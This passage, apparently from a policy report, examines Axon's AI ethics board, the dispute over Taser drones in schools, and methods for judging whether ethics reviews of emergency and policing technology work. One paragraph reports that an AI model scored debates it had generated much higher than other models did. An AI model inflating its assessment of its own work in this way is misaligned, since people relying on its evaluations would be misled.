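The eight who opposed the pilot doubted that the safeguards would work in American policing as it was. Policies need enforcement, which was often lacking. Courts frequently shield officers from lawsuits, and when a suit succeeds, the officer's employer usually pays. The country has about 18,000 police forces of very uneven quality, and the board had designed the pilot for an ideal one. Axon could vet a police force but not everyone the force hired. One study found that in any given year, Florida forces employed nearly 1,100 officers whom another force had fired. Some members also worried that rivals would follow with armed drones that lacked Axon's safeguards.

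Most of these objections concern what would happen after a successful pilot, so even excellent results from a few well-run cities would not have addressed them. The majority's position is therefore consistent but hard to refute with evidence. One could reply that the officers the majority distrusted already carried guns, and that refusing them a less lethal option does not make them better officers.

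The four who supported the pilot thought the safeguards reduced the risks enough to justify a trial in a few cities, given how many people police kill. Some of them considered the requirement for democratic approval particularly important. Their reasons are less well recorded than the majority's. The nine members who had resigned described those reasons in a report they wrote with Policing Project staff, without the three members who stayed on. The Record identifies one of the four as Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organiser in Chicago, who resigned and helped write the report.

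Members also disagreed about where ION made sense. In the most recent year for which they had figures, police killed eleven people in Germany and three in England and Wales. A weapon meant to replace police gunfire has little to replace in those countries and might mainly add to the use of force.

### The announcement about schools

On 2 June 2022, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced drones for a different purpose, responding to school shootings. The drones would sit in school ceilings, in casings similar to smoke detectors, until a teacher pressed a panic button and a trained pilot took control remotely, according to Fortune (2022). Cameras in the school would help the pilot find the attacker. Government Fleet reported that Axon promised a working demonstration in 2023 and a full system in 2024, and said that a human who accepted "legal and moral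 responsibility" would decide on any use of force.

The board had briefly discussed school shootings as a possible use but had never evaluated it or drafted safeguards for it. The new plan also conflicted with the pilot programme's rules, because a remote operator using a school's video system is not at the scene and can't directly see the drone or the suspect. Members also pointed out that mass shooters often wear body armour, which can block a Taser, and that a drone can't open a classroom door. Axon later suggested cutting openings in the doors. The board had long warned the company against constant surveillance, and some members feared that schools would use the cameras to punish pupils for minor offences.

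Axon told the board about the plan shortly before announcing it. Members objected strongly, and Friedman told The Markup that he had begged the chief executive, Rick Smith, to consult them first. On 6 June nine members resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they acknowledged that their role was only advisory and that Axon had rejected some of their advice before. But they could not accept that it had rushed to embrace armed drones linked to surveillance while they were urging it not to act hastily, and they complained that it had bypassed its commitment to consult them. Axon paused the project the day they resigned.

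Friedman and colleagues say the board had twelve members, which matches the eight-to-four vote, but Government Fleet reported thirteen. Both figures could be right if one member did not vote, though neither source mentions this.

### Rick Smith's case

Smith told the Associated Press that he was "catastrophically disappointed" that police in Uvalde had waited more than an hour to confront the gunman (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). In the announcement, he argued that the only workable response to a mass shooter was another person with a gun, and that debates after each attack led nowhere. Police Magazine quoted him as saying that a remotely operated, non-lethal drone would be far safer than sending in an armed human. He compared such drones to sprinklers, which are installed before a fire starts.

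He also agreed with the board that many questions about safety and fairness remained, and said this was why he had gone public, according to Security Magazine. After the resignations, he regretted that members had left before Axon could hear and address their technical questions. He admitted that the company's passion for stopping shootings had led it "to move quickly".

Smith was right that twelve advisers could not hold a national debate about weapons in schools. Axon had also disclosed in its announcement that most of the board had advised against police drones. But Smith had written on Twitter that Axon was "officially beginning development", and he described the announcement as a way to start a conversation only after the resignations. Friedman objected to the timing, because Axon did not expect to have anything ready for a couple of years and could have spent a few weeks listening.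 The board had not yet explained its vote to Smith.

### Axon's drones and 911 software since 2022

Axon remained interested after the pause. In January 2023 Smith announced partnerships with several drone companies, while Axon told The Record that Taser drones in schools were an idea, not a product. That July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. In September it still had no Taser drone for sale. A foundation that held Axon shares had asked other shareholders to vote to end the project, arguing that the school announcement showed a failure of self-governance. Axon replied that drones and better hand-held Tasers together might prevent up to 72% of fatal police shootings.

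In October 2025, Axon's president, Josh Isner, was still describing Taser drones on school roofs, with police retaining authority over force, according to an interview summary, *Axon president Josh Isner on AI-powered policing, the $630M Prepared acquisition* (TBPN Digest, 2025). In November 2026, Axon agreed to invest $1.2 billion in the drone maker Skydio (*Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights*, SecurityInfoWatch, 2026). The deal makes Axon the only distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada (*Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S.*, Roebuck, 2026). Police use such drones to see a scene before officers arrive, and the deal doesn't show that Axon plans to arm the drones.

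Axon has meanwhile combined Prepared and Carbyne, its two 911 software companies, into a product called Axon 911. Isner told The Motley Fool (2025) that help now takes more than two minutes to set off after a call and that AI could cut this to seconds. The software would analyse the call, direct officers to it and launch a drone. This could save time when a building is on fire, but a mistaken or malicious call could put a police drone over someone's home before a dispatcher spotted the problem. If Axon ever armed those drones, an error in its call software could lead to a use of force.

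In September 2022 Axon created an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council to replace the old board. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* lists eight American and seven British members, including people who have been to prison and a mother whose son died from gun violence. The council's membership is much closer than the first board's to what civil rights groups had requested in 2018.

In other respects the council looks weaker. An Axon executive led it in 2023, when The Markup found no operating principles or public reports from it on the company's website. Axon has since offered a year-end report for 2023. Axon also says on its page that the council reviews "a limited number of early stage products per year", whereas Isner told The Motley Fool that it looks at all of them. The page is probably more reliable, because it is more specific and less flattering to Axon. A 911 centre therefore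 can't assume that the council has examined the software it is buying.

Axon's directors can overrule managers and stop a product, which no advisory council can do. According to Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the directors' Enterprise Risk and Compliance Committee oversees the rules and controls for AI, and it met four times in 2025. One of its members is a former Phoenix police chief. Directors from outside the company must normally own at least $200,000 of its shares, which gives them a financial stake in its sales.

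Axon's *2025 Responsibility Report* (2025) promises that the company's robots will never decide by themselves to use force and that it won't make intentionally lethal weapons. Both promises match the old board's safeguards, but the report's principles don't include the supervisor's lock or approval by a legislature.

### What the board could and could not do

The board knew about ION in 2021, early enough to question engineers and shape the pilot. It could also embarrass the company, though members' confidentiality agreements barred them from criticising the drones publicly until Axon announced them in June 2022. If Axon had quietly continued development, members would have had to rely on its promise of a public report.

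Resigning had the quickest effect, but members could do it only once. Afterwards they had no access to Axon's plans, and the company appeared to have removed their old reports from its website by September 2023. The dispute did no obvious harm to Axon's business, as its revenue rose from $1.2 billion in 2022 to $2.8 billion in 2025. Axon values its reputation and has told investors on an earnings call that its record on privacy and ethics helps it win customers, but it can still advertise that record, which the departed members helped to build.

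The board could not delay the announcement, make Smith hear its reasons first, or keep the project paused. According to Isner, the school system that Axon had promised for 2024 was still in development in late 2025. The resignations may have contributed to the delay, but so may technical problems or a lack of interest from schools.

### Would stronger rules have worked?

A bare duty to consult the board would have changed little, because Axon had already promised to do so. The promise, published in 2019, was to let members discuss risky products before launch, and Axon could argue that its June 2022 announcement was not a launch. A better rule would cover announcements, treat a new use as a new product, and set a waiting period. Sixty days would have been a small delay for a system due in 2024, and would have given the board time to explain its vote and examine the school plan. Smith could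 still have gone ahead, but only after hearing the objections about doors and body armour.

A veto would have stopped the pilot, and the school drones too if it covered new uses. It would also have given great power to a few unelected people. If two members had switched sides, the vote would have been tied. A company that faced a veto might pick milder members, or describe a risky product as harmless so that the board wouldn't review it. In emergency medicine, a mistaken veto could lead to deaths by blocking a tool that detects cardiac arrests.

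A temporary veto looks more sensible. The board could block a product for six months. After that, the company's directors could overrule the board in a recorded vote, with published reasons. This would suit weapons and tools that influence who gets an ambulance, but not a transcription feature. Even a permanent veto would bind only one company. By July 2025 another firm, Campus Guardian Angel, was showing school police its drones for use against mass shooters, according to WBUR's *Inside the growing industry to defend schools from mass shootings*.

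A less demanding option would be to require the company to accept, reject or amend each recommendation publicly, in writing and with reasons, before it went ahead. Under the same rule, Seattle's fire department would have had to answer the technology officer's memo in 2019. Companies could still write evasive replies, but anyone could compare a clear acceptance or rejection with the finished product.

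Such a rule would have helped only if the board had also worked faster. The board voted in May 2022 and planned to publish its reasons that autumn, but didn't publish them until January 2023. A page of reasons delivered with the vote would have given Smith something to answer and made it harder for him to complain that he hadn't heard members' questions.

Ryan Calo, one of the members who resigned, concluded that ethics needs law as a "backstop", according to The Markup. A regulator could make the board's safeguards mandatory for every supplier, which would address the fear that less careful rivals would undercut Axon. The board would still be useful because it can see a product years before a regulator does. If the company rejected its advice, the law could require the board to send that advice and the evidence behind it to the regulator, even if the confidentiality agreement prohibited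 this. But legislators would first have to create a regulator with authority over armed drones and 911 software, and suppliers would lobby over its rules.

Until then, buyers can commission reviews themselves. When police in Berkeley, California, proposed using drones as first responders, the city's Police Accountability Board asked a university law centre to examine the plan (Maftah, 2026, *Drone as First Responder*). Such a review comes too late to influence the basic design, but the supplier doesn't choose the reviewers. A 911 centre considering Axon's software could use one to find out what actions the AI can start before a dispatcher agrees, and whether the centre can switch off automatic drone flights.

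## How can anyone tell whether a review worked?

When a city commissions an outside review or a company sets up an ethics board, deciding whether it was worthwhile means judging whether the reviewers deliberated well, whether their advice changed the tool or its use, and whether people were better off as a result. These judgements have to be made separately because a service may ignore a careful board or follow bad advice.

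### Scoring the deliberation

Political scientists have a published way to score a debate. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, introduced the Discourse Quality Index, which rests on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that people should settle what to do by giving and criticising reasons. Coders go through a transcript speech by speech. They score only speeches that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or shouldn't happen, and give each of these seven codes:

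| Code | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: an interruption disturbs the speaker | 1: the speaker can take part normally |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason | 3: at least two complete reasons |
| Content of justification | 0: the interests of particular groups | 2: the common good, meaning the greatest number or the worst off |
| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
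| Respect for other people's demands | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them | 3: acknowledges and values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: sticks to a position | 2: proposes a compromise on the matter at hand |

Suppose a board is discussing a nurse line. A member who says only that callers with chest pain should never go there scores 0 for level of justification. If she adds that nurses are slow, she scores 1, because she has given a reason but not connected it to the harm. If she explains that nurse-ordered ambulances have no time limit, so someone having a heart attack could wait for hours, she scores 2. If she gives a second complete reason, she scores 3.

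Two of the index's inventors tested it on 56 speeches from a 1998 House of Commons debate and agreed on 91.5% of 504 judgements. A third of those judgements were on points where every speech received the same score, and agreement falls to 87% without them. They agreed 73% of the time on level of justification, which is probably the most useful code for an ethics board. Coders who hadn't designed the index might agree less.

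A high score doesn't mean the board got its facts right. A member could give two complete reasons, both based on a false error rate, and still score 3. Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge that the index doesn't measure sincerity or the substance of arguments, and that it misses people who never took part in the discussion. Bächtiger and Lindell point out that there is no agreed score above which deliberation counts as good. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that such scores capture how participants talk rather than whether they reason together, and cites evidence that respectful, well-run discussions can leave people no better informed.

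Scoring by hand is slow, so boards may want to use AI. For *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), three AI models scored 35 debates that one of them, GPT-6-sol, had generated. GPT-6-sol gave its own debates an average of 2.75 out of 3 for level of justification, while the other two models gave them 1.95. Even those two agreed only weakly on level of justification, with a kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *From DQI to C-DQI* (2026) looks for scoring rules that several models apply consistently, which should reduce the effect of any one model's quirks. A board would still need people to score some of the same speeches as a check.

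One fairly easy way to check a review is to count how much each member spoke. Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues (2022), in *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, counted almost 659,000 words spoken by voting members at 49 meetings of US expert panels on medical devices. Members spoke about 1,250 words each on average, and women spoke 187 fewer than men. Members who were neither physicians nor statisticians, such as engineers and bioethicists, spoke 213 fewer words than physicians, but their odds of voting against a device were more than twice as high. Profession and gender explained less than 5% of the variation in how much people spoke, so these averages are a poor guide to any one member. Still, the findings suggest that a chair who hears mostly from the physicians may miss objections.

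*Institutional Review Board Assessment*, which is about the committees that review research on people, recommends checking minutes or recordings for missing voices and asking members whether they feel heard. But a survey may not detect that someone no longer wants to object. *(Epistemic) Injustice and Resistance in Canadian Research Ethics Governance* quotes Slaven, a community member who asked fewer basic questions as she came to identify with the professionals on her board. She might well have said in a survey that she felt comfortable. Counting each member's questions from year to year would be more likely to reveal the change.

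A board can also check whether evidence changed its members' minds. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) asked participants for their stance on a policy at three points, and twice asked how certain they were and how well they understood it. Before seeing any test results, members of an ethics board could privately write down whether they would approve a tool and what miss rate would change their answer, then answer again after the meeting. If a member set her limit at 5% and then approved a tool that misses 12%, she should be able to say what persuaded her. Deliberation can be good even if no one changes their view, since the evidence may support what members already thought.

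### Following each recommendation

One of the better-documented boards advises West Midlands Police in England on data and AI. For *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) studied the board's minutes and held 26 interviews. They found that the board influenced projects, but that no public document systematically recorded whether the police had followed its recommendations. Oswald chairs the board, so she has an interest in a favourable finding, though the study does criticise how the board works.

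The committee, now known as the Ethics Panel, has since reviewed a chatbot that answers calls to 101, the UK's non-emergency police number. The West Midlands Police Ethics Panel's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* describes several changes that followed its advice. Together the two documents allow some recommendations to be traced, though only part of the way:

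| Concern | What the police did | What we would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Callers might think the chatbot was a person | Told callers that it wasn't | Whether callers understood, and how many hung up |
| The chatbot might fail callers with language barriers or a real emergency | Let callers bypass it and reach a human | How many needed to, and how long it took |
| A model predicting serious violence was right only 54% of the time | Shelved it, partly for this reason, after also finding a coding error that had flattered the figure | Whether a later project revived the idea |
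| A model predicting reoffending used stop and search records in which officers had found nothing | Removed those records | Whether its errors still fell more heavily on some groups |

The committee had more trouble keeping track of tools after approving them. "I don't know that we ever go back and look at them," one member told Oswald and colleagues. A police evaluation of the reoffending model in 2021 and 2022 found it 92% accurate overall, mainly because it was right about the many people it didn't flag. It was right about only 38% of the people it flagged as likely to commit serious crimes, a marked fall since the first tests. The committee's minutes record no comment on this fall. The police later rebuilt the model, which raised the figure at first.

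Meta's Oversight Board keeps a more useful record. The board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 60 recommendations that published information shows Meta carried out in full, and 47 that it carried out in part. For another 47, Meta said it had acted or was already doing what the board wanted, but published nothing to prove it. Meta declined 46, including 12 after studying whether they were feasible. Meta also reports on its own progress. According to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026), it had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. In a separate appendix for the second half of that year, Meta marked 21 as complete and 49 as in progress.

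An emergency service could keep a similar but much shorter public list. For each recommendation, it would give the date, the reply (acceptance, partial acceptance or refusal), the reasons, the person responsible, and where to find evidence of any change. If the service missed the deadline, the entry would read "no reply", so nobody could mistake silence for agreement. Seattle's 2019 memo would have been listed as unanswered, and Axon's promise on face recognition would have stayed on the list with its conditions.

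The share of a board's advice that a service accepts is a poor measure by itself, because the board can raise it by asking for things the service already planned to do. Maisel-Campbell and colleagues cite a finding that the US drug regulator approved nearly 90% of the applications its advisory panels supported, but the regulator might have approved most of them anyway. To show that a review influenced its decisions, a service would have to record its plans before the review and compare them with what it launched.

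### Measuring what happened to people

A review's advice may not help anyone, even if the service follows it completely. To find out, the service has to measure what happens to callers, ideally starting before it introduces the tool. More than two years after its live prompts began, Seattle's fire department had no such figures to share.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
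| Misses | Follow up a random sample of calls the tool didn't flag | Checking only the flagged calls hides every miss |
| Delays | Time from the first call until help arrives, including any time with a nurse | A good average can hide a few waits of many hours |
| Overrides | The share of correct and incorrect suggestions that staff rejected | A low total may mean a good tool or automation bias |
| Repeat calls | Callers who ring again within a day about the same problem | People who struggled to make themselves understood may give up |
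| Deaths and serious injuries | Match calls to hospital and death records, then have clinicians judge whether faster help would have mattered | Numbers are small, and some patients would have died anyway |

The service would then compare each figure by language, accent, disability and race. Its call records may show who needed an interpreter, and hospital records may include ethnicity and some disabilities, but few databases have a field for accent. To compare accents, the service could have volunteers with different accents read the same scripted emergencies to the software. If it flags a cardiac arrest for one speaker and misses it for another, the wording isn't the cause. Volunteers reading a script don't sound like people in a panic, though, so the service would still need to check a sample of real calls.

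### Why a safe pilot can leave fairness unknown

If a service transfers 3,000 callers to a nurse line during a pilot and finds no serious harm, the true risk could still be above zero. If each transfer carries a risk *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* transfers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest risk still reasonably compatible with the result, about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

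For 3,000 transfers, the upper limit is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. A service that later transferred 30,000 callers a year could therefore seriously harm up to 30 of them a year, even though its pilot recorded no serious harm.

If 5% of the transferred callers, or 150 people, speak little English and none of them came to harm either, the upper limit on the risk for this group is 3/150, or 1 in 50. Even if their true risk were 1 in 200, five times the upper limit for callers as a whole, there would be a 47% chance of seeing no harm among the 150. To bring the group's limit down to 1 in 1,000, the service would need 3,000 transfers from that group without harm, and so 60,000 in total. If the pilot took six months, reaching that number would take ten years.

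The limit is higher for callers who speak little English only because there are fewer of them, so it doesn't mean they face 20 times the risk. For this kind of reason, *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using the rule of three to compare options. The pilot hasn't shown whether the tool is fair.

The calculation also assumes that the service would have discovered any harm. If it learned what happened to only 1,000 of the 3,000 callers, the limit rises to about 1 in 333. Even that may be too low, because callers who died or went into hospital are less likely to answer a follow-up call.

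Unfairness can show up sooner in common problems than in rare ones. Suppose 10% of transferred callers ring back within a day, but 20% do in a group of 150 who speak little English. That is 30 repeat calls instead of the expected 15, which is unlikely to be chance. In a group that size, a rate of 13% could not be distinguished from chance. A service might therefore start by tracking repeat calls and delays, and treat a large gap as a reason to pause before anyone is seriously hurt.

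### Getting more evidence with less risk

In a silent trial, with the tool's advice hidden from staff, a service can count the tool's misses without exposing callers to them. It can also run the software on old recordings and include extra calls from small groups, so it needn't wait ten years for enough callers who speak little English. But neither method shows how dispatchers will react to the tool. In Copenhagen, software that recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did made little difference when they received its alerts.

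A phased rollout tests that reaction. The service turns the tool on for a few randomly chosen dispatch desks, adds more each month, and compares desks with and without it in the same month. Comparing January with July could confuse the tool's effect with the flu season's. Starting small also limits the damage. If transfers seriously harm 1 caller in 500, a first phase of 300 transfers would harm fewer than one person on average, while a full pilot of 3,000 would harm six. The service should decide in advance what results would make it stop, because after months of work even a poor result can look acceptable.

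Neither method produces enough cases to measure very rare harms, so services need to pool their data. If 20 services each ran the imagined pilot, they would have 3,000 transfers of callers who speak little English. If none of those callers came to serious harm, the upper limit on the risk for that group would fall to 1 in 1,000. This figure would be meaningful only if the services used the same version of the tool, defined harm in the same way and followed up their callers equally well. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) write that "it is better to be candid than conservative" and argue for combining a count of zero with whatever else people know about the risk.

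Pools of incident reports are easier to set up but harder to interpret. They include the calls that went wrong but not how many went right, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Entries can also be inaccurate, like the OECD's entry linking Seattle's software to a wrongful death lawsuit. The reports are useful as early warnings that someone then has to investigate.

### What research there is on review

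Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026) surveyed the academic literature for *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*. Their first search of the IEEE, PubMed and Scopus databases returned more than 5,000 results. After they added terms for emergency medical services, 156 separate records remained. They read 40 in full and kept 33.

Of the 33, 23 were reviews or theoretical pieces, three tested or developed a tool, and seven gathered people's views. Most of those seven questioned clinicians. One surveyed parents of children in hospital, but none surveyed patients themselves. These were the issues that came up most often:

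| Issue | Papers that discussed it, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Whether people can understand how the AI reaches its results | 29 |
| Benefits and risks of harm | 29 |
| Bias | 24 |
| Trust | 19 |
| Justice and fairness | 18 |
| Privacy and security | 17 |

Lim and colleagues judged 19 papers mostly positive about AI in emergency care, six mixed and none negative, while eight gave no overall view. These counts don't establish that the technology is beneficial. The researchers included only papers in English and left out reports published outside academic journals and databases, where civil liberties groups and journalists tend to publish. They also didn't assess the quality of the arguments, and they call for more research to test whether the optimism is justified.

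Lim and colleagues also found that many papers treated ethical issues superficially and said little about what makes emergencies different, especially urgency and high stakes. Patients, their families and ambulance crews had received too little attention. Eleven papers discussed which bodies should govern AI and how, but none of the 15 themes they counted was whether review by those bodies works.

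The most direct test would compare tools that went through ethics review with similar tools that didn't. The accounts of Axon's board, AuroraAI, Mayo Clinic and West Midlands Police contain no such comparison, so they can show that a board had influence but not that its influence made people safer.

Committees that review research on people have existed for much longer, but the evidence on them is thin too. In 1996 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, said oversight appeared to have made serious abuses less likely, but it found little data that measured this directly. In 2023, GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* still recommended that the government examine ways to measure whether the committees are effective. A federal advisory committee, SACHRP, responded by calling for shared definitions, new measuring tools and grants to study the question. *Community Consultation for Planned Emergent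 Use Research*, which covers emergency studies where researchers can't obtain patients' consent, also found limited data on which ways of consulting the public work.

It would be hard to compare reviewed and unreviewed tools fairly. Services tend to send their riskiest tools for review, so reviewed tools might do worse even if review helps. Randomly assigning proposals to a full or a brief review would solve this, at least for tools where a brief review is defensible. An easier test would be to give several boards the same invented proposal with known flaws, such as a pilot that never follows up transferred callers, and count how many each board finds. Boards that knew about the test might look harder and find more flaws than they usually would.

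### Counting the cost of delay

Review can also do harm if it delays a tool that would have saved lives. The benefits and harms of review are both uncertain, but rough estimates are better than ignoring either. Suppose a proposed tool has a 50% chance of preventing two deaths a year, a 40% chance of making no difference, and a 10% chance of causing six deaths a year. A review takes six months. It has a 70% chance of stopping the tool if it is harmful and a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it if it is helpful. Without the review, a harmful tool would run for two years before anyone noticed the harm. If the review led a service to reject a helpful tool, the service would take two years to reconsider.

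| Effect of the review | Calculation | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Delays a helpful tool | 50% × 2 a year × half a year | 0.5 caused |
| Wrongly rejects a helpful tool | 50% × 5% × 2 a year × 2 years | 0.1 caused |
| Stops a harmful tool | 10% × 70% × 6 a year × 2 years | 0.84 prevented |

On these figures the review prevents slightly more deaths than it causes, as long as it takes less than about nine months. If the chance of a harmful tool were 2% instead of 10%, the review would prevent only 0.17 deaths and cause 0.6. The length of a review should therefore depend on how likely the tool is to do harm and how bad that harm could be. Lim and colleagues suggest that urgency may justify more flexible standards in some emergencies, while high stakes may call for stricter ones. A cardiac arrest alert is both urgent and high-stakes, so choosing between flexible and strict standards requires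 an estimate like this one.

A service should count only the delay that the review adds. If signing a contract and training dispatchers would take four months anyway, a six-month review that starts at the same time adds two months. Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible* reports that the West Midlands committee did not impede operational policing. But one police interviewee complained to Oswald and colleagues that finished tools sat unused while staff waited for the committee's "permission", which they didn't need. Recording when each tool was ready, when the committee replied and when the police started using the tool would show how much time was lost, and whether the committee or a misunderstanding of its role caused the delay.

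The service can also run the tool silently during the review, so reviewers would have results from local calls before they decide. If the tool was clearly finding cardiac arrests that dispatchers had missed, the reviewers would have good reason to finish early.
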